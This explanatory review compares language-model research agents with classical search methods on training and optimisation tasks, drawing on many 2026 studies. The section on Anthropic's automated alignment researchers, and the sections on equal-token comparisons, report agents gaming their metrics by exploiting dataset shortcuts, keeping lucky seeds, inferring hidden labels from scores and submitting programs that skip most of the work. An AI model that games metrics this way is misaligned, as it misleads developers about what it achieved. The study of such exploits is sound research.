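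Peng and colleagues measured how much an agent's own experiments contribute. In one of their tasks, agents improved a rule for packing items of sizes 20 to 100 into bins of capacity 150, as the items arrive one at a time. The score depended on how far the number of bins exceeded a theoretical minimum. Before submitting anything, one agent generated 400 sequences of items and looked at where the standard rule wasted space. Gaps of less than 20 units, which no item can fill, made up 58% of the waste. The agent then estimated how much space a bin with a given gap would eventually waste, and wrote a rule that places each item where it reduces this expected waste the most. The excess over the minimum fell from about 6.5% to 5.5% on the agent's own sequences, and from 6.55% to 5.39% on the hidden ones used for scoring.

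Peng and colleagues then ran the same search without the tool for experiments. The agents kept their instructions, archive of programs and record of past scores, but the final excess was 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points higher with each of three language models. Without experiments, their results did not differ significantly from those of OpenEvolve, an open-source system in the style of AlphaEvolve, though with only five runs per method and model, the comparison could have missed a small difference. The advantage of experimenting also held on sequences that none of the methods had seen.

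A task on discovering equations shows the contrast between explaining and score-guided trial and error more directly. One equation contained a frequency that the standard fitting program kept getting wrong. Agents with the experiment tool tested possible frequencies against the data, and two of the three submitted the exact equation on their first attempt. One agent without the tool began submitting trial frequencies on its 54th attempt, used the returned errors to adjust them, and found the right value on its 107th.

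### How the cycle goes wrong

A wrong explanation can score very well. Li and colleagues also used ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. In one puzzle, the rule involved left–right symmetry. AdaEvolve's best program tried three kinds of symmetry and kept whichever preserved the most cells. It got 99.5% of the cells right, but only two of the four examples were entirely correct. On 22 puzzles that Li and colleagues' agent solved and AdaEvolve mostly failed, AdaEvolve's programs typically got 90–99% of the cells right with the wrong rule.

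Their own agent made mistakes of this kind too. While writing instructions for a model that solves competition mathematics problems, it assumed the model needed more mathematical tips. The tips raised accuracy on the training problems from 60% to 66.7%, but accuracy on separate validation problems was 50.2%, slightly below the 51.1% without them. The agent gave up on this explanation and spent the rest of the run simplifying the instructions.

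Small-scale checks can also mislead, because an idea may work only under the conditions of the check. Wen and colleagues took one of their agents' best ideas, a way of correcting the weak model's labels, from small models to Anthropic's production training system. The gain there was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect the signal they extracted from the larger model was too weak, and they did not try richer ways of extracting it.

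Agents can also become fixated. When Wen and colleagues ran several agents in parallel without assigning them different directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the model on its own labels. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Stateless Language Agents*. In a long search for faster GPU code, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), though the search continued to a billion. The agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they used no tools. Restarting them didn't help, because each agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

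Another weakness is forgetting. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines of code added during a search were identical to lines the same search had deleted earlier. In the hyperparameter study by Ferreira and colleagues, two language-model methods ran out of memory about as often as random search, although they could see the full record of failures. TPE builds past results into its densities, and CMA-ES builds them into its mean and covariance, so neither depends on an agent noticing an old result in a long record.

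Better record-keeping can reduce the problem. Li and colleagues' agent kept a file of lessons and a record of its search. Without them, its score on programming and command-line tasks fell from 53.3% to 48.2%. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a separate program keeps the results and gives each new agent a summary. The summary lists crashes separately from ideas that ran properly but brought no improvement, so that the agent doesn't mistake a bug for evidence against an idea.

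### Knowing the task and knowing the metric

An agent can have two advantages over a search that uses only scores, and people often confuse them. Task knowledge is general knowledge of what makes recipes work, such as that the learning rate should usually fall toward the end of training. Metric knowledge is a model of how one metric is scored, such as that all 500 word problems have whole-number answers below 100.

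We can write a recipe's score as *M* = *Q* + *E*, where *Q* is the quality the developers want and *E* is whatever the recipe gains through gaps in the metric. Task knowledge helps an agent raise *Q*. Metric knowledge can help raise both, because an agent that understands how the metric awards points may also see where it rewards the wrong thing. For example, an agent that only knows how to train good mathematics models has no particular reason to train one to guess small whole numbers, but working out the answer pattern would give it one, at least if its only goal is a higher score. Metric knowledge therefore favours exploits, unlike task knowledge, and some research agents have used it to exploit metrics.

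The small model in *Evolution through Large Models* had only task knowledge. It had learned how people usually repair code, but it had no access to the tests used to score its repairs. The corrected learning-rate schedule also mostly reflects task knowledge, since it would probably improve the classifier's results on any reasonable test, given the same limit on training time.

Li and colleagues' agent used its knowledge of the metric when it wrote instructions for a model that answers trivia questions. The metric required an exact match with the reference answer. The agent sorted the model's 126 failures and found that 57 involved wordy answers, such as a full sentence about a film director when the reference answer was "no". It told the model to answer with the shortest possible phrase, and accuracy reached 66%, although the model had learned nothing new. Whether this counts as an exploit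 depends on whether the developers wanted short answers.

Knowing how a metric works can also be harmless. The packing rule depends on no item being smaller than 20, which the agent knew from the description of how the test sequences were generated. But the researchers wanted to use fewer bins, so there was no gap between the metric and their goal to exploit. The rule might do worse if smaller items arrived, but that would limit where it applies rather than make it a trick.

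Existing experiments do not clearly show how much each kind of knowledge contributes. Li and colleagues gave a new agent the lessons file from an earlier search for a language-model recipe. The agent started with a loss of 0.977 instead of about 0.998, so the lessons clearly helped. However, both searches used the same task and metric, and the file could have held either kind of knowledge. In another test, they let the agent see how the model had done on each validation problem instead of only the overall accuracy. The final test score fell from 52% to around 50%, which they attribute to overfitting. We would expect this drop if details of the metric drew the agent toward *E*, but it amounts to less than one problem on a 30-problem test.

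Selection alone can also produce a misleading score, as it did with Sims's falling creatures. Pelleriti and colleagues used private tests to rescore four systems' programs for competitive programming tasks, and found that two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points.

When an agent beats TPE, its score doesn't show which kind of knowledge was responsible. A developer could run the same agent twice, once with a full description of the metric and once with only the task and the scores, and compare the best recipe from each run on a held-out test. If the description raised the metric but not the held-out result, the extra points probably came from *E*.

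## Measured comparisons of language-model agents with classical search

Several research groups have given language-model agents and classical search methods the same task and the same number of training runs. The winner depends largely on the number of runs and on whether the agent can change the training code or only a list of settings.

### A day of short runs on autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is an open-source project in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a language model. The model has about 50 million weights, and each training run lasts five minutes on one GPU. The metric is bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of validation text, so lower is better. Karpathy's own agent lowered this to about 0.978 in fewer than 100 runs.

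Ferreira and colleagues used this task to compare nine methods. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU and ran three times with different random seeds. All started from Karpathy's default recipe, which scores about 0.991. Most could change only 14 settings, such as the model's depth, the batch size and several learning rates. A script collected these settings from the training code, and the researchers chose a range for each. Runs that exceeded the memory limit got a penalty score of 100, to steer the methods away from such recipes.

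| Method | Can change | Mean best score | Runs out of memory | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% | 0.138 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% | 0.196 |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | all training code | 0.9770 | 5% | – |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% | 0.158 |
| Agent, Qwen3.5 27B | all training code | 0.9814 | 12% | – |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% | 0.273 |
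| Agent, Qwen3.5 27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% | 0.035 |

The spread is the average standard deviation of the settings a method tried, with each setting's range scaled to run from 0 to 1.

TPE improved on the default recipe by about 0.014, nearly four times as much as random search did. The agent with the same 14 settings improved on it by less than 0.001. The agent almost never ran out of memory, but it hardly moved away from the default, and its spread was about an eighth of random search's. An agent that stays this close to the default will not reach an edge solution, no matter how many runs it gets.

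That agent was a mid-sized open model, though, and Ferreira and colleagues had turned off its reasoning mode. They tried their strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only with code editing and in the hybrid method Centaur. So the poor result on the fixed list may not apply to stronger models.

### What freedom to edit code adds

The agent did much better when it was allowed to rewrite the training code. With Opus 4.6, it practically tied with TPE: the gap was 0.0002, about a tenth of the usual variation between repeats. With the mid-sized Qwen model, it did somewhat worse, and classical methods found an equally good recipe about four times as fast.

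Code editing matters because it frees the search from the list of settings. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) gives examples from the autoresearch task. In its first 40 iterations, one agent changed a constant in the optimizer, swapped the model's normalization layers for a different kind, and trained on fewer but longer passages. None of the 14 settings covers any of these changes. (The paper is mainly about how such agents' ideas narrow later on.)

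*Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a run that went further. The agent began by scaling up the model's ordinary layers, then devised a sparse memory component and rebalanced the rest of the model around it. It removed parts one at a time to check that they helped, and finished by tuning the batch size and learning-rate schedule. TPE could have done the final tuning, but it could not have proposed the memory component because nobody had included one in the search space.

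Editing code also gives a model more ways to fail. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.8 billion weights, ended at 0.9910, no better than the default recipe. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 87–94% of runs failed, nearly always because the program crashed. But on the fixed list of settings, the smallest Qwen model did about as well as the one with 27 billion weights.

TPE and the code-editing agent nearly tied, but they searched different spaces, so the result doesn't show that they search equally well. TPE tuned a short list of settings that an expert programmer had thought worth exposing, within ranges that researchers had chosen. The agent searched a far larger space, with more good recipes and many more broken ones. It also had no tools. It received the best program so far and a record of earlier runs, and returned a complete new program in one reply. It couldn't time a training step or examine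 the data first, so it had only some of the advantages of informed search.

### Pairing a language model with CMA-ES

The best score came from Centaur, a hybrid that Ferreira and colleagues built. CMA-ES proposes every recipe, but on 30% of trials Centaur shows the proposal to a language model. The model also gets the mean, step size and covariance matrix that CMA-ES has learned, the five best recipes and the last 20 results. The model can replace the proposal and nearly always does. CMA-ES updates itself from the result either way.

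In one run, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and long-range attention in every layer. The language model changed the batch size to 64, because GPUs work more efficiently with powers of two, and switched to short-range attention, which saves memory. The revised recipe set a record for that run. CMA-ES could have learned these preferences only from the scores of many recipes.

But the model's proposals were no better on average than those of CMA-ES. In that run, the model made 32% of the proposals and produced 25% of the improvements. The model may help by moving CMA-ES into better regions, which CMA-ES then explores. Centaur got worse when the model made most of the proposals, reaching only 0.9902 when the 27-billion-weight Qwen model made 80% of them.

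CMA-ES alone varied widely between runs. Its best run scored 0.9741, about as good as Centaur's average with Opus 4.6, and its worst scored 0.9829. Centaur's results varied much less, so part of its advantage is consistency. With three runs per method on a single task, it is hard to say how large the rest of its advantage is.

*Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?* reports a similar pattern on an artificial problem, in which the methods had to find the lowest point of a function shaped like a stretched bowl. Over five random seeds, a language model beat random search but did much worse than TPE, and a hybrid of the model and TPE had the best average result. The results of both methods that used the model varied a lot between seeds. The problem contains no learning rates or batch sizes, so a model's knowledge of machine learning doesn't help.

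### Newer agents with small budgets

Agents do better when they can use tools. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, tested agents in five domains, including artificial functions and tuning machine learning models. They mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from September 2026. On the artificial functions, random search scored 0.216, the model scored 0.460 when it only proposed candidates, and TPE scored 0.481, the same order as in the earlier study. When the model could also write and run Python code, it scored 0.661 and beat every classical method.

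The agent also scored highest, at 0.554, on 25 tasks of tuning settings for conventional machine learning models. The best classical method, which fits a Gaussian process (a statistical model) to the earlier results, scored 0.432. CMA-ES scored 0.361, TPE 0.344 and random search 0.273.

This seems to contradict the results on autoresearch, but the budgets were very different. Ferreira and colleagues' methods had time for about 300 runs or more, while each method here got five shared starting results and only 25 new trials. By default, TPE often draws its first ten trials at random.

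The scoring also rewards speed. Chen and colleagues measure the quality of the best candidate after each trial and compute **score = 0.7 × average over all trials + 0.3 × final value**. Suppose two searches both finish with a quality of 0.8, but one gets there on the first trial and the other stays at zero until the 25th and last. The fast search scores 0.80 and the slow one about 0.26.

Other evidence suggests that the agent's advantage comes mostly from a good start. On four tasks, Chen and colleagues started the search with the agent and then switched to TuRBO, which fits Gaussian processes in small regions around good candidates. This combination scored 0.570, about the same as using the agent throughout, while TuRBO alone scored 0.475. With 200 new trials, TuRBO clearly beat the agent at tuning databases (0.660 to 0.525), but the agent narrowly beat the best classical method at laying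 out chips (0.544 to 0.527).

Some of that good start comes from task knowledge. When Chen and colleagues hid the names of the task and its settings on six realistic problems, the agent's average score fell from 0.595 to 0.465. Keeping the names and adding expert advice lowered the average slightly, from 0.595 to 0.569. In a separate experiment with 12 unnamed settings, four of which mattered, correct advice about which four and how they affected the score raised the agent's average from 0.685 to 0.872. With advice about the wrong settings, the agent scored 0.682, about the same as with no advice.

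*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) compared methods on tabular data with equal budgets and attributed the language model's head start to a default configuration. A classical search could get the same head start by beginning from that configuration. In the autoresearch comparison, every method started from Karpathy's default, which may be one reason the agents had no lead.

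A head start can still help when training runs are expensive. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) compared a language model, given 20 trials, with TPE, given 25, at adapting neural operators, networks that learn to solve differential equations. The language model's recipes had lower error on held-out data in five of six comparisons. TPE's median error was 1.9 times the language model's for adaptation within one family of equations and 2.5 times for adaptation to another family.

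*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller budget. It has 30 tasks from real research code, and each method gets a baseline result and five more runs. A score of 0 matches the baseline, and 1 matches the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.305, while random search scored −0.034 and TPE −0.113. But only the last run counts, even if an earlier one was better. An agent can return to its best recipe for the last run, while random search is no more likely to do well on its fifth draw than on its first. The scoring rule, rather than better search, may therefore explain part of the agents' lead.

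Chen and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in these tests, on one task from each of their five domains. Its average score of 0.591 was the highest of seven models, compared with 0.584 for the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and about 0.49 for the Gaussian-process method. On the one task that involved tuning a machine learning model, it scored 0.617 and the classical method scored 0.585. A single task with few runs can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would also beat the classical method in a search of several hundred runs.

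### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam video

The largest of these studies is *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026). Two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent 27 days designing models to detect collisions in dashcam video, and the system completed 10,469 experiments. The agents chose among feature extractors, network designs, losses and training settings, which gave 108,000 possible combinations, not counting the continuous settings. The metric was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the model ranks collision clips above the others.

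After 50 experiments, the agents had reached 0.985 and random search 0.965. After 100, random search had risen to 0.975 and the agents had not improved. Li also reports that the best recipe of the whole study scored 0.9245, which can't be on the same scale as the agents' 0.985. The difference between the agents and random search may still be meaningful, but relying on the absolute figures would be unwise.

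The comparison also gives the agents a large head start. Li counts only the 3,003 experiments completed after the last of several bug fixes, so the agents' "first 50" came after more than 7,000 earlier experiments. By then the agents strongly favored V-JEPA 2, a video feature extractor that all of the top 100 recipes used. Random search started without that experience and trained only 172 recipes.

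In Li, two baselines, TPE and random selection, reached higher scores than the agents after 50, 100 and 500 experiments. However, both picked from recipes the agents had already designed. If a search gets better over time, its best recipes come late, and drawing from all its recipes in random order will move some of the best ones earlier. These baselines therefore don't show that classical search would have done better without the agents' recipes.

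The winning combination paired V-JEPA 2, one of six feature extractors, with Zipformer, one of five network designs. A random draw picks that pair one time in 30, so random search has a 95% chance of trying it within 89 runs, though it would still have to find good values for the remaining settings. The agents took ten days to try V-JEPA 2, whereas random search had it as an option from the start. If the agents' work is the reason V-JEPA 2 was among random search's options, the comparison doesn't measure that contribution.

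The agents went beyond the original list once, when they joined the features from three extractors. Random search could not have proposed this, but the best of more than 50 variants ranked only tenth.

The agents also failed to catch serious faults in their own experiments. For much of the study, the code scored models on contaminated data and ignored the loss the agents had chosen. The agents kept proposing recipes until people found and fixed the bugs. They saw a leaderboard, summaries of recent experiments and reports of crashes. An agent can use that information to improve a recipe, but can't easily tell from it that a score doesn't measure what it should.

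### The search strategy around the model

In many systems, a fixed program decides which of its earlier attempts a language model should build on. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested how much this program matters by running six search strategies on 18 machine learning research tasks, all with GPT-5.4. Each strategy had 100 steps per task and three attempts. The agents saw only validation results, and at the end the researchers tested the best version once on data the agents had never seen.

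The most elaborate strategy, a tree search with several stages, gained 0.193 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of each task's metric. A greedy strategy in the style of autoresearch, which keeps a change only if the score improves, gained 0.192. The other four gained between 0.132 and 0.178. The greedy strategy did well on tasks where small changes often helped and poorly where they rarely did. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts greedily and branches out when it stops improving. It gained 0.208.

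Without a random or classical baseline, these results don't show how much the language model contributed. The average gap between validation and test gains was 0.025 to 0.045, depending on the strategy, which suggests that most gains were not just luck on the validation data. Some could still come from exploits, which can carry over to new data scored by the same metric.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, asked whether building on earlier attempts helps at all. They ran three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX, on five programming tasks. EvoX also changes its own selection rule. Each system had 40 runs of 200 proposals per task. For comparison, the researchers drew 8,000 programs per task from the same model, GPT-5 mini, giving it only the task description each time. This independent sampling ignores earlier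 results, as a blind sweep does, but it still uses the model's knowledge of programming.

An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because the model had to read earlier programs first, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. With equal token budgets, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than independent sampling's in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it was 23–28% higher.

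The sampling pool limited how long this comparison could run. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so a longer search might favour it more. Evolution also did better with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring on average 30% higher than independent sampling on three of the tasks.

### Exploits in the equal-token comparison

On a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, the evolutionary method AdaEvolve had a 2% advantage over independent sampling when Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300. Before they applied that check, AdaEvolve's best program had scored five times as high as the best independent sample, because it scheduled just three transactions and the scoring code accepted the result.

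Such programs won in three of the 120 evolutionary runs on this task. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the trick, since an evolutionary search builds on whatever scores well. The fivefold gap suggests that none of the independent samples had found the trick, provided the researchers had not already removed invalid samples. But they don't report how many samples were exploits, and three runs won by exploits are too few to show that evolution finds exploits sooner. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the audit found no such program among 118 winners.

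Whether exploits appeared depended on the scoring code. In 22 of 120 runs on a task about serving language models, the highest-scoring program answered as few as 2% of requests. The researchers excluded such programs by setting a minimum success rate. The audit found no exploits on the two geometry tasks, where the scoring code checked the output properly.

Most of the other comparisons leave little room for exploits. A model gets a low bits-per-byte score by predicting the validation text well, and the agent in the autoresearch comparison is instructed not to change the file that prepares the evaluation. The recipe that learns most in five minutes may still not be the best for a longer run, but TPE can benefit from that gap as easily as an agent. Chen and colleagues keep the scoring code outside the agent's workspace and tell the agent not to reconstruct it. These precautions make the tests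 better at measuring how well agents search for good recipes, but they also mean that the results provide little evidence about whether agents find exploits sooner.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would need a metric with a known flaw and a held-out test that shows when a recipe has exploited it. The team with the school mathematics benchmark could keep the 500 problems, whose answers are all whole numbers below 100, and write a held-out set with fractions and large numbers. All the searchers would choose from the same list of training data and settings, including some data that teaches a model to guess small whole numbers. The team could estimate how rare the exploits are by training small models with many random recipes, and then count how many runs each searcher needs to find one.

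The comparison should include a blind sweep, TPE and two versions of the same agent. To isolate the effect of knowing the metric, one version should see only the task and the scores, while the other can also read the benchmark and the scoring code. A separate test could let the agents edit code and write their own data, because a fixed list of options leaves out any exploit its author hasn't thought of.

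Such a test would need many repeats. If exploits won in 2.5% of searches, as they did in the transaction task, three searches would have only a 7% chance of producing one. The team would need about 900 searches with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2.5% and 5%. It would also have to check the blind sweep's recipes as carefully as the agents', or it would miss exploits that the sweep found by chance.

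None of the comparisons above meets these conditions. Oved and colleagues come closest, since they applied the same checks to both sides. They could get closer without new searches by rerunning all the saved programs for the transaction task, both evolved and independently sampled, and counting how many leave transactions out.

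## Agents that built recipes around the score

Most agents in the previous comparisons had small budgets and metrics with few loopholes. Wen and colleagues gave a team of agents five days, freedom to invent whole training methods, and a metric that turned out to have several loopholes. The agents reached very high scores. Some of their recipes were new and legitimate, and others exploited these loopholes.

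### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. Alignment researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than humans. The weak teacher was a chat model with 0.5 billion weights, and the strong student was a pretrained model with 4 billion. In the main task, a model reads two chat replies and predicts which one people preferred. The teacher labelled the training pairs, with some errors. A recipe could use those labels and anything the student had learned in pretraining, but not the correct labels.

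The metric was the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and a ceiling that the student closes: **PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)**. The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of the pairs right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 64.6% right has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.23. At 79.4%, its PGR would be 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

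The accuracies in this example are invented, but the two PGRs are the study's main results. Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for a total of 800 agent-hours, and the computing and model calls cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent got a deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, but they posted findings on a shared forum and could download one another's code. The correct labels stayed outside the sandboxes. An agent could send its student's predictions to a server as often as it liked, and the server returned the PGR each time.

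The comparison favored the agents. The researchers tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' code. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also score their attempts without limit, which probably matters more. Wen and colleagues point out that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts on data whose scores guided the search.

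### An unusual recipe within the rules

Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas intuitive but called a few alien. Their example is Overlap Density, which reached a PGR of 0.75. It trains the student on only half of the teacher's labels, choosing those that fit best with how the student already represents the data.

The recipe begins by running every training example through the pretrained student and recording the output of one layer as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Examples that the student processes in similar ways get embeddings that lie close together. The recipe then computes four scores for each example:

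- **Predictability.** A simple classifier learns to predict the teacher's labels from the embeddings. It trains on part of the data and makes predictions for the rest, so it can't have memorized the label it is predicting. The score is high if the classifier expects the label that the teacher gave.
- **Agreement.** This is the share of the example's nearest neighbours that have the same teacher label. If nine of ten neighbours share it, the score is 0.9.
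- **Density.** This score is high if the nearest neighbours are very close, which means the student represents many similar examples.
- **Moderate confidence.** This score peaks when the teacher is about 89% sure of its label. A teacher close to 50% is nearly guessing, and one close to 100% may be relying on a shortcut.

The four scores have different scales, so the recipe converts each into standard deviations above or below the average and takes a weighted sum. With every weight set to 1, an example with converted scores of 1.2, 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5 gets a total of 2.2. The recipe keeps the half of the examples with the highest totals, balances the two possible answers, and fine-tunes the student on the teacher's labels for that half.

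This should work well when the teacher's mistakes are scattered, because a wrong label then tends to differ from the labels around it, and the recipe drops it. If the teacher mislabels a whole type of example, the neighbouring labels will be wrong in the same way, and the recipe will keep them.

Overlap Density is legitimate because it uses only the teacher's labels and the student's own representations, both of which the task allowed. A blind sweep could easily have found good weights for the four scores if a programmer had already written code to compute them. Without that code, the sweep could not have tried the recipe.

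Another of the agents' recipes, which reached 0.93, changes how the student learns. After one ordinary pass of gradient descent, it tries random changes to a small set of added weights and moves toward those that make the student's predictions confident and consistent when the two replies swap places. This second step needs no labels, because a good judge should prefer the same reply whichever comes first.

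### The exploits and the reach of a blind sweep

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. Wen and colleagues describe four kinds, none of which they had predicted. They had tried to make the data hard to exploit, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new exploits, much as one would expect from Arbital's concept of the nearest unblocked strategy. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours.

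Nobody has run a blind sweep on the same tasks, so we can only judge from how sweeps work whether one would have found these exploits.

**Dataset shortcuts.** In the mathematics and coding tasks, the agents found patterns that happened to correlate with the correct labels because of how the researchers had assembled the data. A sweep could also find some shortcuts like these, because gradient descent picks up any pattern that helps it match the training labels. Some randomly drawn recipes may produce models that rely on such a pattern, and the sweep will keep those recipes if they score well. But the agents looked for the patterns directly and built methods around them that didn't use the teacher. A sweep could try such a method only if someone had put it on the sweep's list. The shortcuts also worked on the harder test questions that Wen and colleagues had set aside, so those questions did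 not expose them.

**Lucky seeds.** A random seed is a number that fixes the chance parts of a training run, such as the order of the data. Some agents trained the same recipe with many seeds and kept the luckiest result. A sweep makes the same blind selection whenever it keeps the top score. PGR makes the effect look larger because it divides by the gap between teacher and ceiling. If accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 100 runs will be about 2.5 points above average. With the 20-point gap from the earlier example, that adds about 0.125 to the PGR.

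In the most extreme case, an agent used the model from the luckiest seed to train the next generation of models, then picked the luckiest of those. This is more than a blind sweep does, but a simple score-guided search could do it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the same habit in newer agents. Of 39 confirmed attempts to cheat, 26 were re-runs of an unchanged method, and no other kind of attempt succeeded.

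**Inferring hidden labels.** Some agents used the returned scores to work out correct labels they were not supposed to have. A blind sweep can't do this because it ignores earlier scores when it chooses what to try. Keeping the best of *n* runs does leak some information about the test labels, but at most log₂ *n* bits, which is under seven bits for 100 runs and about 13 for 10,000. One bit is enough to settle one yes-or-no label. An agent that designs its submissions to be informative can learn something from every score.

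Some agents bypassed the coding task by obtaining the answers without using the teacher or the student. A sweep over training recipes can't do this, because every option on its list trains a model.

A blind sweep would certainly have picked lucky seeds and might have found some shortcuts by chance, but it would almost never have produced the other two kinds. For those, an agent has to work out how the server computes the score or notice that the answers are available some other way.

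Anthropic reports that the researchers detected these exploits and disqualified the entries, so the 0.97 doesn't depend on any known exploit. Luck is harder to remove than the others, because even a recipe that doesn't exploit the scoring benefits from luck when only its best run counts.

### What carried over to other data

Wen and colleagues moved two of the agents' recipes from the chat task to mathematics and coding, where a model has to judge whether a solution is correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the method. According to Anthropic, the best recipe reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which are much less accurate for code.

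These results are good evidence that the best recipe is a real advance on problems of this kind, because a recipe that only exploited the chat data would be unlikely to close most of the gap in mathematics.

The evidence from Anthropic's production system is weaker, both for and against the recipes. The half-point gain there was within the noise, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had "vanished in production". But the researchers tried only one recipe, on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting recipe, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The recipe that scored 0.97 may never have been tested in production. Even so, Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were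 developed on.

### How the agents' ideas narrow

A second team of nine agents, given no assigned directions, soon converged on the few ideas mentioned earlier. To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, and computed the entropy of the families in use at each moment. This entropy ranges from zero, when all nine agents are in one family, to log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, when each is in a different one. The undirected team still reached a PGR of just under 0.7, almost three times the human score, compared with 0.97 for the directed team.

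Some of that difference could be luck, since there was only one team of each kind, but it suggests the variety behind the best result came partly from the people who assigned the directions. More detailed guidance didn't help. In development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but the pool leaned heavily toward a few approaches, and many ideas that sounded well-founded failed in practice.

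Sharing may be part of the cause. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in teams mainly to how the agents are connected and influence one another, rather than to weakness in the models.

But a single agent also narrows over time. *Beneath the Diff* followed agents that repeatedly edited training code or prompts on four tasks, keeping each change that raised the metric. Over 500 iterations, the edits stayed as varied in the text of their code, but the number of distinct kinds of idea behind them fell by 50–70%.

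The narrowing coincided with gains that didn't fully carry over to other tests. The study compared its agent, Claude Opus 4.7, with a program that drew edits at random from those the model had proposed in its first iteration. The program therefore used the model's knowledge of the task but didn't learn from earlier results which edits to try. After 300 iterations of fine-tuning a small model on mathematics, the agent had raised the metric by 11.7 points and the random program by 5.6. On separate tests of related skills, 38% of the agent's gain remained (about 4.4 points), compared with 74% of the random program's (about 4.1 points), so nearly all of the agent's lead was specific to the metric. The other three tasks show the same pattern, with the agent at most slightly ahead on the separate tests.

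Not all of the lost gain comes from exploits, however. The separate tests measured somewhat different skills, so even a genuine improvement might carry over only partly. An experiment gives better reason to blame the narrowing. The researchers favoured neglected kinds of edit and blocked near-repeats, without using any scores from the separate tests. This raised the average share of the gain that carried over from 44% to 71%, and the gain on the metric itself hardly fell.

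### Ten hours to improve a model

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a research problem with unusual rules. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the more ordinary job of making a pretrained model as good as possible on one benchmark. Each agent had ten hours on one GPU and access to the internet, but no starter code or training data. The researchers used four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights and seven benchmarks, giving 28 combinations. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science questions, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling, in which a model has to turn a request into a correctly written command for another program.

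Agents could use any training method and any data except the benchmark's test questions. They had to train the model they were given and could not change the scoring code. Another language model checked each run for cheating, and any run it flagged got the untrained model's score.

The best agent averages 27.9% in the latest version of *PostTrainBench*, which appeared at ICML, and 23.2% in a version from March. The companies' own finished versions of the same models average 51.1%. Untrained models average only 7.5%, partly because they often give their answers in the wrong format. In the March version, showing the untrained models a few worked examples raised their average to 18.1%, so much of the agents' gain may come from teaching the models how to present an answer. The agents ran on models released by early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

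Agents sometimes beat the companies on narrow targets. An agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scores 67%. Another small model, SmolLM3-3B, reached 91%, compared with 84% for the official version, even though its developers had trained it for tool use. The official versions have to be good at many things, while the agent only had to improve one. We would expect this result from building a recipe around a metric, and it isn't an exploit as long as the developer wants function calling.

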